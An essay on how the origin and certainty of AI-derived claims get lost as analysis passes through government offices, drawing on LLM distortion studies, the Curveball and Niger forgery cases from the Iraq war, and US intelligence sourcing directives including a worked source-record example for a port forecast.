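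On average across the tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4 nano, changed the level of certainty in 30 percent of its outputs, and the worst, LLaMA 3.3, in 49 percent. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In news rewriting, the hardest task, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small version of Gemini 3.1 each changed the certainty about three times in four. Human journalists do this too, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which the media inflated around 30 percent of scientific findings.

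Judging certainty is partly subjective, and the people who checked the method agreed only weakly with one another. The language model that did the scoring matched their average judgment better than a typical individual checker did, which gives some reason to trust the totals but less reason to trust the score for any single sentence.

These results can't be combined with those of Peters and Chin-Yee to show a trend, because the two teams measured different things. *Generics in science communication* (2026) adds that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping, unquantified wording for scientific findings, which the human respondents clearly disliked. The tendency therefore persisted into 2026, at least in the small, cheap models that an office might use to summarize documents in bulk. None of these experiments included the strongest current models, so we don't know whether they share it. *Possible or Definite?*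 (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, scores separately whether a model keeps a diagnosis and whether it keeps the doubt attached to it. The same design would work for origin labels, with separate scores for whether a model keeps a claim and whether it keeps the claim's label.

### Repeated rewriting

Each office that handles an assessment may run it through a language model. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied an extreme version of this, in which small models translated short texts from English into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus was fined instead of the driver, and the fine was in dollars. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision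 with a rock.

Translating text through French reduced its factual accuracy far less than translating it through Thai. Rephrasing in English also steadily reduced accuracy, and did so faster when several models took turns. In an earlier telephone-game study, Perez and colleagues (2024) tracked tone, toxicity, difficulty and length along such chains, but not factual accuracy.

No ministry rewrites a paragraph 100 times, and today's models are much stronger than the ones tested here, so the early rounds of newer tests are a better guide. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase the same sentence five times. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. With medical sentences, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20 percent of examples after one round and 40 percent after five. A chain as long as the ministry's can therefore double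 the distortion in some kinds of text.

Studies conflict on whether to make the model's choice of words less random. Mohamed and colleagues and Peters and Chin-Yee found that less randomness kept the output closer to the original, but Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness made the distortion of certainty worse. Tighter prompts helped in both chain experiments, although Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy backfired. An office that relies on a prompt to protect its labels should test that prompt on its own documents.

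### Speaking from memory

An adviser briefing a minister has to state a claim's source aloud, and in a five-minute meeting that takes time from the claim itself. This is a likelier cause of the loss than forgetting, which probably plays little part because the adviser briefs the minister soon after reading the page. If nobody records the conversation, as nobody recorded the West Midlands call with the Dutch police, there is no record to check later.

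Forgetting a claim's source matters more over weeks. Around 1950, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. At first the distrusted sources persuaded fewer readers, but about a month later the difference had largely gone. Reminding people of the source could restore the difference, which suggests that they had mainly stopped connecting the source with the claim rather than forgotten it. Psychologists call the delayed gain in persuasion the sleeper effect. It proved hard to reproduce and appears most reliably when people learn that a source is doubtful only after they have taken in the message.

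A reader meets a notice at the foot of a report saying that the office used AI in the same order, after the conclusions. If the effect carries over to such labels, a minister could read the label, properly discount the conclusion that day, and repeat it in cabinet a month later with full confidence. The classic experiments concerned human sources, so this is a plausible extension of their findings, not a measured effect of AI labels.

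### The senior signature

The section head's signature shows who is accountable for the forecast but not who or what did the reasoning, and readers who see a name may not look further. House style often removes the remaining clues, because official reports avoid "I" and seldom describe the author's tools.

In March and Simon's terms, readers take a signature as a sign that somebody else has already dealt with the doubt. Doubts about an Iraqi informant softened similarly as they moved up through the CIA before the 2003 war, and in Birmingham the Copilot sentence gained the authority of a senior officer's report. Neither case can show how much the signature contributed. Researchers could measure this by sending the same text with and without a senior name and counting how many readers ask how it was made.

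Research on institutions is limited more generally. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review, finds more evidence on how individual users respond to stated uncertainty than on what organizations do with it. It also finds little guidance on how recorded doubts should change the level of checking or the conditions for using a system. Origin labels face the same problem, because a label may reach the right office without changing what people there do.

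### Reasons to leave the label off

In the handoffs so far, people lose the label without meaning to, but some also have a motive to drop it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The Transparency Dilemma* that people who disclose their use of AI lose the trust of others. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 percent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent when the designers disclosed it.

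Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy. People see work done with AI as less proper than they expect of someone in that role. Neither softer wording nor mandatory disclosure prevented the loss. People who often used AI themselves also trusted disclosers less, which suggests that the loss may not disappear as the tools become familiar, although Schilke and Reimann leave that question open.

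The form of the label may still matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail readers of AI-assisted news got about the use of AI, and reports that some disclosures did not lower trust. None of this research studied ministers or commanders reading analysis. Trusting a person less is also different from thinking a claim is less likely to be true, and some loss of trust may be deserved where the tool is weak.

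The number of staff who act on this motive is harder to establish. Schilke and Reimann write in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* that many users are cautious about disclosing that they use AI. A survey could estimate the number, but people who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it on a questionnaire, so the estimate would probably be too low.

The usual argument for disclosure, that concealment is riskier, holds only if exposure is likely enough. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that trust falls further when someone is exposed later than when they disclose. Suppose disclosure reduces a reader's trust in an analyst by 18 percent, and exposure would reduce it by 40 percent (a figure chosen only for illustration). Silence then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 45 percent. The chance is far lower than that for a routine report that nobody will examine.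 Even if a ministry checked one report in ten and caught every unlabeled use of AI, the chance would be only 10 percent, and analysts would still keep more trust on average by staying silent.

A ministry could instead require every report to state what AI did, even if the answer is "nothing". Schilke and Reimann's result on mandatory disclosure suggests that reports made with AI would still lose some trust. But an analyst who wanted to hide the use of AI would then have to write something false, which is much harder than leaving a line blank.

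## What Curveball and other Iraq failures show about false corroboration

Investigators traced the intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq through emails, drafts and interviews, in more detail than anyone has yet managed for a case involving AI. The failures also show that labeling a claim's origin does not stop people from wrongly believing it. American analysts knew that a crucial claim came from a man they had never questioned, but they believed it because other evidence seemed to confirm it.

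In a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment issued in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier assessments they had said only that it might. They changed their judgment mainly because they believed Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants, and nearly all the evidence for the plants came from one Iraqi, codenamed Curveball. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found no sign of the plants, and the CIA concluded that Curveball had made them up.

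### One man and a hundred reports

Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes how he told his story to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. He spoke in English and Arabic, and the Germans translated his words into German. The BND shared his story with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, whose officers translated it back into English. By September 2001, the DIA had sent almost 100 reports to other US agencies.

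The BND would not let the Americans question Curveball. It said that he refused to talk to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. One American official met him in May 2000 to help check whether he had ever been exposed to a biological agent. The official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover.

No American agency vetted Curveball at the start. The DIA branch that handled his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether the information was credible. Analysts could judge whether the plants he described would work, but they had no way to check whether he had worked on one.

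The agencies nevertheless became more certain. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm Iraq had produced biological agents, although "credible reporting from a single source" suggested it had. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA director, told senators "we know" that Iraq could produce them in mobile units. The estimate a month later attributed its claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources. By then three other informants had mentioned mobile facilities, each in a single report.

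The number of reports may have been persuasive. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the big factor in the change was "this body of reporting" (*Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, 2004). But a hundred reports from one man can all be false if he is lying.

The estimate's source descriptor called Curveball an Iraqi defector "deemed credible". The agencies apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally take it to mean that he was trustworthy. A better descriptor might have read: "The source is an asylum seeker questioned by a foreign service that finds him hard to handle. We have no direct access to him."

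### What the confirmations confirmed

Analysts had several reasons for thinking that other evidence supported Curveball.

| Apparent support | What it established |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of the sites he named | The buildings existed, but analysts saw no mobile plants |
| Iraqi notes about mobile fermentation, found in 1995 | Iraq had considered the idea |
| US contractors' work on his design | Such a plant could work |
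| Favourable judgments by several foreign services | They found his account credible, and at least one was receiving the same reporting |
| One report from another asylum seeker | Very little, because he withdrew his account in October 2003 |
| One report from a source linked to an Iraqi exile group | Nothing, because the DIA had declared him a fabricator |
| One report from a fourth informant about units on trucks and railway cars | Uncertain, because most details are secret |

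The first three findings were accurate, but they did not test whether Curveball was telling the truth about weapons. A former employee could describe a real building and then invent what happened inside it. Suppose an honest former employee would describe the buildings correctly nine times in ten, and a lying one eight times in ten. If the probability that Curveball is honest starts at 50 percent, a correct description raises it only to about 53 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

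Satellite images offered a much better test of Curveball's account. They showed a wall blocking the route he said trailers used to enter and leave one site. Analysts set this aside, partly because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When images failed to show mobile equipment at a place another informant had named, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. They had reason to suspect deception, since Iraq had concealed weapons work before. But if analysts treat a failure to see the plants as further evidence that they exist, no image can count against the claim.

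After the invasion, US-led forces found two trailers. In May 2003 the CIA presented them as probable mobile weapons plants, and thus as evidence that Iraq had a biological weapons program. Curveball identified parts in photographs of the trailers as like those he had described. This made the reasoning circular, because the agencies were relying on Curveball to interpret the evidence that was supposed to confirm his story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

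### A warning that stayed separate from the report

Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, brought one of the supporting sources to the DIA's attention in February 2002. The DIA officer who questioned him thought he had been coached and was embellishing. According to the Senate committee, the DIA's report left out these suspicions and described him as "considered reliable". His account concerned mobile laboratories for research, so even if true, it would not have confirmed Curveball's claim about production.

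In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice, which warns other agencies that a source has invented information. But it did not recall the man's report or attach the notice to it. To know that the report was suspect, later readers had to remember the notice and recognize the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text.

Analysts started using the report again in July. It went into the October estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but later said he had not realized the information came from this source.

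The DIA had issued the notice within about two months of the report, and its warning was correct. If an office emails its staff that a chatbot got a paragraph wrong but leaves the paragraph in its shared files, it is likewise relying on them to remember the error.

### How the doubts about Curveball faded

CIA officers had reasons to doubt Curveball well before the estimate. In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it believed much of his reporting but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. The CIA's biological weapons analysts saw such messages, but the CIA did not share its operational messages about him with analysts at other agencies.

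That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative. By Drumheller's account, the German said Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. According to Tenet's memoir, which Prados cites, the German denied years later having called Curveball a fabricator and said the warning was only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

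Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, also said he had not known in December how central Curveball was. Officers who had heard the doubts about Curveball did not know how much depended on him, and policymakers who read the estimate had not heard the doubts. A single sentence stating both the doubts and his importance would have helped both groups.

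On 19 December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, called a meeting to settle the CIA's view of Curveball's reporting. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that the CIA should not rely on it because nobody had properly vetted him, the BND had doubts, and his story had improved over time. She also noted that he had become less helpful after Germany gave him the right to stay. The CIA's biological weapons analyst replied that his account was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Both remembered the exchange as heated.

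Henoch had been gentler in an email before the meeting. She wrote that Curveball probably had some access to what he described and was possibly "embellishing, a bit".

McLaughlin's assistant, who regarded the analyst as the authority on the case, wrote a summary the next day and sent it to the analyst. The memorandum said the agencies had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review" and gave five reasons, including the buildings in the satellite images and the workable design. It then acknowledged that "legitimate questions" remained because the Germans refused access. A later question-and-answer section mentioned that the BND might be lowering its opinion of him. A reader who stopped after the five reasons would not have known about the serious dispute.

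The memorandum seems to have gone no further. The assistant said he would have used it to brief McLaughlin in person, but McLaughlin did not remember hearing about the meeting or any specific doubts. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in Germany warned headquarters again that nobody could verify Curveball's information. Powell and his staff then spent days at the CIA trying to remove weak material from his speech. They kept the claim about the mobile plants, and Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness account of them "has been corroborated by other sources".

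The people involved still disagree about who received a warning.

| Occasion | Those who say they gave a warning | Those they say they warned |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting in December 2002 | Henoch says Pavitt told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball | Pavitt does not recall the meeting, but agrees that he would have left the judgment to analysts |
| A meeting shortly before the speech | Drumheller says he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator | McLaughlin does not remember any such meeting, and his official calendar does not show one |
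| A phone call the night before the speech | Drumheller says he told Tenet that the German reporting had problems | Tenet agrees that they spoke, but says they did not discuss Curveball |

Henoch and Pavitt both remembered Drumheller telling them around that time about the conversation with McLaughlin. This makes it less likely that Drumheller invented the story years later, but neither is an independent witness to the meeting because both heard about it from him. McLaughlin did remember asking the biological weapons analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances, so he must have known of some question about the source, though perhaps not how serious it was.

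Prados includes findings from the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush had appointed to investigate. The commission did not resolve these disputes, but it concluded that the objections to Curveball "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and softened further as they moved up the CIA. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts on to Powell.

### Whether this was circular reporting

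Circular reporting describes only part of the Curveball case. The foreign services' approval was partly circular, because at least one of them was judging the same Curveball reporting. Curveball's identification of the trailers was also partly circular. But no public evidence shows that the three other informants got their stories from him. The main failure was relying on a single source whom other weak evidence seemed to support.

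Tracing each report to its origin exposes circular reporting, but here it would have led to four separate men and might have made the case look stronger. A checker also had to ask whether each man was reliable and whether his report supported the particular claim.

### The uranium from Niger

The term fits another Iraqi case better. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. All three were based on information from one foreign service, which the reports did not name. The second included what the service called the "verbatim text" of an agreement, and the sale was supposed to cover 500 tons a year. The CIA did not know how the service had obtained the information.

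In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the sale. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted they were authentic, because of an odd stamp and a companion paper about an absurd military alliance that included Iraq and Iran. A CIA officer seems to have collected a set at a meeting that month and filed it without passing it on. The CIA's analysts did not ask for copies because they thought they already had the verbatim text.

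Copying only the text of the documents left out the stamps, signatures and letterheads that showed they were forged, and translation removed further clues. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later. The CIA also concluded that its three earlier reports had come from the same forgeries.

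The CIA's reporting gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday, and the forged papers contained the same mistake. Such a specific shared error is good evidence that one text derives from the other, but a language model can remove errors like this when it rewords a text.

France then appeared to confirm the story. In November 2002 a senior official at the French foreign ministry told American diplomats that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger and believed it. France seemed well placed to know, because a French-led consortium ran Niger's mines. On 4 March 2003 the US government learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same forged documents, so the French report was not independent confirmation.

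In February, the CIA asked a foreign service whether its information about a 1999 uranium deal came from another service, and was told that it was "of national origin". The Senate committee's published report conceals the service's name, so the answer may have been true. But a service can vouch for the origin of its information only as far back as its own records go.

Britain's role remains disputed. In January 2003 President Bush cited the British government for the claim that Iraq had sought African uranium, partly because Britain had already published it. The attribution was accurate, but CIA officials had told Congress the previous October that they thought Britain had overstated the claim. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence from a foreign service, which it refused to disclose. Vincent Cannistraro, a former senior CIA official, told The Independent's Sunday edition that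 this intelligence seemed to come from "the same false and discredited source". RFE/RL reports that Rocco Martino, who sold the forged file, said his customers included British and French intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Italian Denies Link to Niger File* reports that Italy's spy chief denied his service had any role in the file. These statements do not show whether Britain also had a genuine second source.

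The State Department's intelligence bureau had objected to the uranium claim in the October 2002 estimate, calling it "highly dubious". While formatting the final version, the editors moved the discussion of aluminium tubes into an annex and accidentally moved this objection with it. The objection ended up about 60 pages from the uranium claim, and the bureau's analysts did not notice. In December the State Department drafted a public fact sheet saying that Iraq's latest weapons declaration to the UN ignored efforts to procure uranium from Niger. The bureau asked for the word "reported" before "efforts", but the request arrived after the draft had gone to the press office, and the department published the sheet without the word.

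Some supporting claims stayed in use after the forgeries were exposed. The US Navy had reported that uranium from Niger was being stored in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer visited the warehouse in December 2002 without a radiation detector and saw only what looked like bales of cotton. In June 2003, the DIA still cited the Navy report as evidence, apart from the forgeries, that Iraq had sought uranium. In March, it had also cited a businessman's fax about a shipment of similar size, but the fax did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger.

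### Comparing Curveball with a language model

Many reports can rest on one answer from a language model, just as many rested on the claims of one asylum seeker, Curveball. An analyst can also create false corroboration by asking the model the same question ten times. Matching answers show that the model is consistent, but they are not ten sources, because a model that misreads a document may misread it the same way each time.

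Checks on an AI-written report can fail in the same way as they did with the satellite images. In the gas example, a checker might confirm that the pipeline exists, that the minister quoted holds that office and that all six links work. None of this shows that a cut by February is likely. The checker has to find the evidence for that claim and ask whether it would look different if no cut were coming.

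Readers of an AI-written report may have as little access to its basis as the Americans had to Curveball. They cannot see the prompt or the inputs unless someone kept them. The analyst's doubts may stay in a chat window or an email, just as the CIA's concerns stayed in messages that most readers of the estimate never saw. An organization can fix much of this by saving the material, whereas the CIA needed Germany's permission to question Curveball. These records still do not show everything that shaped an answer, including what a commercial model learned in training.

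The comparison is weaker on motive. The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to get asylum, and Henoch distrusted him partly because his behaviour changed after he received it. A language model has no comparable personal stake in an energy forecast, so looking for one will not reveal which answers it made up. Checking the wording of the prompt is more useful, because a model may repeat what the questioner already seems to believe.

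A model is also much easier to test than a source like Curveball. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the wall. An analyst can question a model the same afternoon, remove one article from its inputs to see whether the conclusion changes, or ask it to argue that exports will continue. The ministry can also test it on past winters, although its training data may already include how those winters turned out. Repeating the original run is harder, because it requires the same model version, prompt and inputs, and a new web search may return different articles.

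## Writing the source record when AI is used

An analyst who saves the details of a model's run still has to decide what to tell readers about it. Suppose a trade ministry wants to know whether a foreign port will stay open. On 3 March an analyst gives a language model 40 shipping reports and gets back the judgment that the port is likely to close to commercial ships within a month. The analyst puts this judgment at the top of a report, with the endnote "Source: open sources".

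The endnote is true, and a busy editor might accept it, but it would be just as true if the analyst had spent a week reading all 40 reports or had seen only one headline. A reader cannot use it to find the reports, to learn that a model made the judgment, or to notice that many of the reports repeat one another.

### What Directive 206 requires

The US rules against citations like "open sources" are in ODNI's 2015 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206). The directive mainly requires analysts to write a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgment, estimate, alternative view or level of confidence depends on one. The endnote gives the information's producer, title and date, and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it, all of which are missing from "open sources".

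Every endnote also needs a source descriptor, unless the main text already contains one. It can cover how old the information is, how the source got access to it, what the source's motives might be and whether someone may be trying to deceive. An analyst who takes a descriptor from an intelligence report and changes it substantially has to say so and explain why. This makes it harder for doubts about a source to be weakened unnoticed as each office copies the descriptor from the one before.

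A source summary statement weighs the sources together. It should name the ones that matter most to the main judgments and identify which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". ODNI requires the endnotes but only strongly encourages the summary statement. After Iraq, that order of priority looks wrong, because correct endnotes for the four informants on the mobile weapons plants would not have told readers how little three of them added. For the port, the statement might read:

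> The forecast depends mainly on one shipping agent's notice, which 12 of the 40 reports repeat. A port authority bulletin shows fewer bookings for harbour pilots, which is consistent with either a coming closure or a quiet season. The model's judgment is not separate evidence.

The directive's rule that analysts should cite the most original source available needs care when AI is involved. If the model only found a fact in a report, such as the date when tug crews will stop work, the endnote should cite that report. But if the analyst cites only reports for the model's forecast, readers will assume that a person read them and made the forecast. The forecast needs one endnote for the model and others for the reports the model used.

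Directive 206 also allows optional citations for background, but not solely to show how much material the analyst went through. This is a sensible rule against padding, but readers of an AI judgment need a way to see everything the model received. The full list of 40 reports therefore belongs in the source record, as a description of the inputs.

Agencies must keep a record of any cited source that could disappear, and one of ODNI's examples is the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the example also fits a session with a chatbot. Agencies must keep the record for at least one year or, if the product has a stated time horizon, for that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. Read literally, this might let the ministry delete the record of a one-month forecast after a month, just when it becomes clear whether the port closed. ODNI probably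 had long-range estimates in mind, and a ministry that borrows the rule should keep every record for at least a year.

The directive covers only the types of finished product that each agency nominates, so a draft or an email can contain the same forecast without an endnote.

### What the 2024 standard added for AI

In the intelligence bill for fiscal 2024, members of Congress had already proposed requiring the director of national intelligence to brief Congress on whether these rules were enough for AI, including whether analysts had enough guidance on being open with customers. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now lists that section of the bill as defunct.

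On 2 December 2024, ODNI issued Standard 206-01, which applies Directive 206 to public, commercial and open-source information. The standard is unclassified and publicly available online (ODNI, 2025). MeriTalk reports that ODNI cited the growth of such information and the increasing usefulness of AI as reasons for the standard. According to Pangea Research, which has published a detailed explanation for practitioners, the 2017 version did not mention AI.

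Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post with a checklist for analysts, lists what a citation of an AI tool should contain:

- the name of the tool or system
- performance measures, such as precision and recall
- the origin of the training data
- the model's version and relevant parameters

Although the checklist does not mention the prompt, a source record should include it in full because, for a language model, the prompt probably matters more to a later reader than any other setting. Pangea Research explains that a generative system will summarize the same reports differently if the analyst rephrases the request or the system's standing instructions change.

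The performance measures suit some tools much better than others. Precision is the share of a tool's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. If software marks 50 objects as ships in satellite images, is right about 45 of them, and misses 15 other ships, its precision is 90 percent (45/50) and its recall is 75 percent (45/60). No such figures exist for a single forecast about a port. The ministry could calculate similar figures by testing the model on past port crises, but until it does, the accurate entry is "not tested on port closures". A developer's score on a general exam would not help the reader judge the forecast.

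The standard also covers data that an agency buys from a middleman. Pangea Research explains that if the provider did not create the data, the citation should state who owns or created the original, where it is hosted, and what the provider changed or added. Pangea's example is a background-check platform that collects court records, credit files and other public filings. Citing only the platform does not show which records it holds or how old they are.

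In the port case, 31 of the 40 reports came from a data vendor. The vendor's files name the original publisher of each, so the analyst can discover that 12 of them repeat one notice. Without the publishers' names, the ministry would seem to have 12 independent reports that agree. The vendor also translated 14 of the reports by machine before selling them, so a second AI system had shaped the evidence before the analyst opened a chat window.

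The standard requires different amounts of sourcing for different products. Pangea describes full citations and descriptors for an analytic assessment, simple identification of sources for a daily media summary, and good metadata for an internal database. Simply identifying the sources made sense when a summary was mostly a list of articles. A language model can easily add an interpretation while summarizing, and its summary may then need full citations and descriptors.

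Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, matching the tool's training data to the source's access, its accuracy to reliability, and its known failures to limitations. The comparison is useful for reminding analysts to describe the tool, but it is misleading about access, because the model's information about the port came from the 40 reports. Its training data mostly affected how it interpreted them. Treating the model as a source could also lead a careless reader to count the 40 reports and the model as 41 sources that agree.

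Calling the model a method avoids that error. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, already expects analysts to identify both the sources and the methodologies behind their judgments. One endnote can cover both if it makes clear that the model processed the evidence and did not add to it.

### The full source record for the port

The record below goes in a file that any reader with access can open from the endnote. The analyst can complete most of it in a few minutes on the day of the analysis, but might be unable to reconstruct it a year later.

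| Entry | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Judgment | "The port is likely to close to commercial ships by 3 April." |
| What the AI did | Chose six reports as the most relevant, summarized them and made the judgment, including the word "likely" |
| Tool and settings | Name and exact version of the model; default settings; web search off; one run on 3 March |
| Prompt | "Using only the attached reports, judge whether the port will close to commercial ships within a month. Give reasons and cite the reports." The file also holds the system's standing instructions and the complete answer |
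| Inputs | 40 reports dated 3 February to 2 March, with copies: 31 from a data vendor and nine from public websites |
| Original producers | Twelve reports repeat a notice of 18 February from one shipping agent, who says unpaid tug crews will stop work at the end of March |
| Changes before the run | The vendor translated 14 reports by machine |
| Training data | The developer publishes only a general description |
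| Performance | Not tested on port closures |
| Checks made | The analyst sorted all 40 reports by original producer and opened the six that the model cited. Four repeat the agent's notice, one is the port authority's bulletin on pilot bookings, and one concerns another port with a similar name |
| Checks not made | Nobody has read the other 34 reports in full, compared the translations with the originals or contacted the agent |
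| Known limits | The prompt did not ask about a partial closure. None of the reports covers the port operator's finances |
| Accepted by | The analyst's name and the date |

Few ministers will open this file, so the report itself needs a source descriptor that fits in two lines:

> A language model made this judgment from 40 shipping reports. It relied mainly on a notice from one shipping agent, which several of the reports repeat. An analyst checked the six reports the model cited and found one irrelevant. Nobody has tested the model on port closures.

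The descriptor includes the facts that might change a decision. For example, a minister who learns that the forecast depends on one agent can ask an official to call that agent. The descriptor leaves out the version, settings and prompt because a minister cannot use them.

Analysts should not have to research a model's training data for every report. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, requires the US agencies to set up a shared registry of their models. With a similar registry, the port analyst would enter only the model's name and version, and the registry entry would hold its test results and known faults. Engineers could add any new fault they found in one place. The analyst would still have to save the prompt, the inputs and the human checks, because those differ with every run.

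### Recording what the analyst checked

Many offices would replace both rows about checks with "reviewed by an analyst". That could mean someone read all 40 reports or only corrected the punctuation. It also leaves out the most useful fact in the port record, that one of the six cited reports concerned the wrong port. A reader who knows this has a reason to examine the model's other claims about the evidence.

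A useful entry names the item, what the analyst compared it with, what the comparison showed and what nobody checked. Recording the gaps lets the next person continue without repeating work, though it may feel like confessing to carelessness. At five minutes a report, opening six takes 30 minutes and opening all 40 takes more than three hours. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* that checking AI output by hand can use up the time that AI saved, so most offices will check only a part and need to record which part.

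The six cited reports are also a poor sample, because the model picked them to support its answer. Evidence that the port will stay open, if there is any, is more likely to be among the other 34. The analyst could read six of those at random. If four of the 34 contain contrary evidence, the chance that a random six include none of them is about 44 percent (28 × 27 × 26 × 25 divided by 34 × 33 × 32 × 31). A careful reader can judge how weak the reassurance is from an entry that reads "six further reports, chosen at random, contained no contrary evidence", but not from one that reads "reviewed".

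Directive 505 holds staff accountable for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Readers can tell whether staff did so in a particular case only if someone recorded the result. If an office's records mention no corrections over a year, either the model is excellent or staff have not been checking it properly.

### When Directive 505 requires a notice

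An organization with a complete source record must still decide whether to tell readers that AI was used. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025. It requires intelligence agencies to tell recipients when the agencies' AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence suggests a watermark as one way to do this. Agencies can leave the notice out if it would endanger operations, security, or sources and methods.

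The port forecast clearly qualifies, because the model produced it. Other cases are harder because the directive does not define "substantially". A model that selects six reports out of 40 may have influenced the conclusion more than one that drafts three paragraphs from an analyst's notes, even though the second wrote far more of the text.

Directive 505 also has a large exemption. Except for its rules on risk management, it does not apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency uses it on the terms offered to the public, has not modified it, and follows other laws and policies. Suppose two analysts put the same 40 public reports into two chatbots, one run by their agency and one free on the web, and get the same answer. Directive 505 requires only the first analyst to tell readers about the AI. The second must still cite the tool under Directive 206 and its 2024 standard, but in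 an endnote that few readers may open.

Under the directive, agencies should also keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and design AI that lets staff follow Directive 206 where relevant. These provisions could help preserve provenance more than the notice does. If the ministry's chat tool automatically saved the prompt, file list and version, the analyst would only need to write the entries about judgment and checking.

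A chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies is responsible for carrying all this out. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (July 2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was doing that job. The House intelligence committee has passed a bill that would write the post into law. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes Directives 206 and 505 and Standard 206-01, with a notice that policies are under review to align them with executive direction.

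Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate intelligence committee reported in May, has a section entitled "Clear labeling of artificial intelligence outputs for targeting workflows". *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, a press release from the office of Senator Mark Kelly, the amendment's author, describes it more broadly, as a requirement to mark "all outputs from an AI system" visibly for every user. The section's title suggests that it covers only AI that helps choose military targets. If so, it would not apply to a forecast about a port, or probably to a cargo report like the one about the Chinese ship until someone used it to plan a strike.

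### The British argument for a threshold

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues to find out when and how to tell senior officials and ministers about AI. The researchers worked at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Between June 2023 and January 2024, they reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion of a simulated crisis, with 16 senior officials.

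The exercise concerned election security. Participants received assessments that drew on invented results from a plausible machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They scrutinized this intelligence much more closely than is usual for other kinds. All were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted support from other sources. They generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They would use its results to start an investigation, but not as the only grounds for a high-stakes action.

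A minority of participants asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model and how it had performed before. Participants with technical knowledge then led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel comfortable deciding anything.

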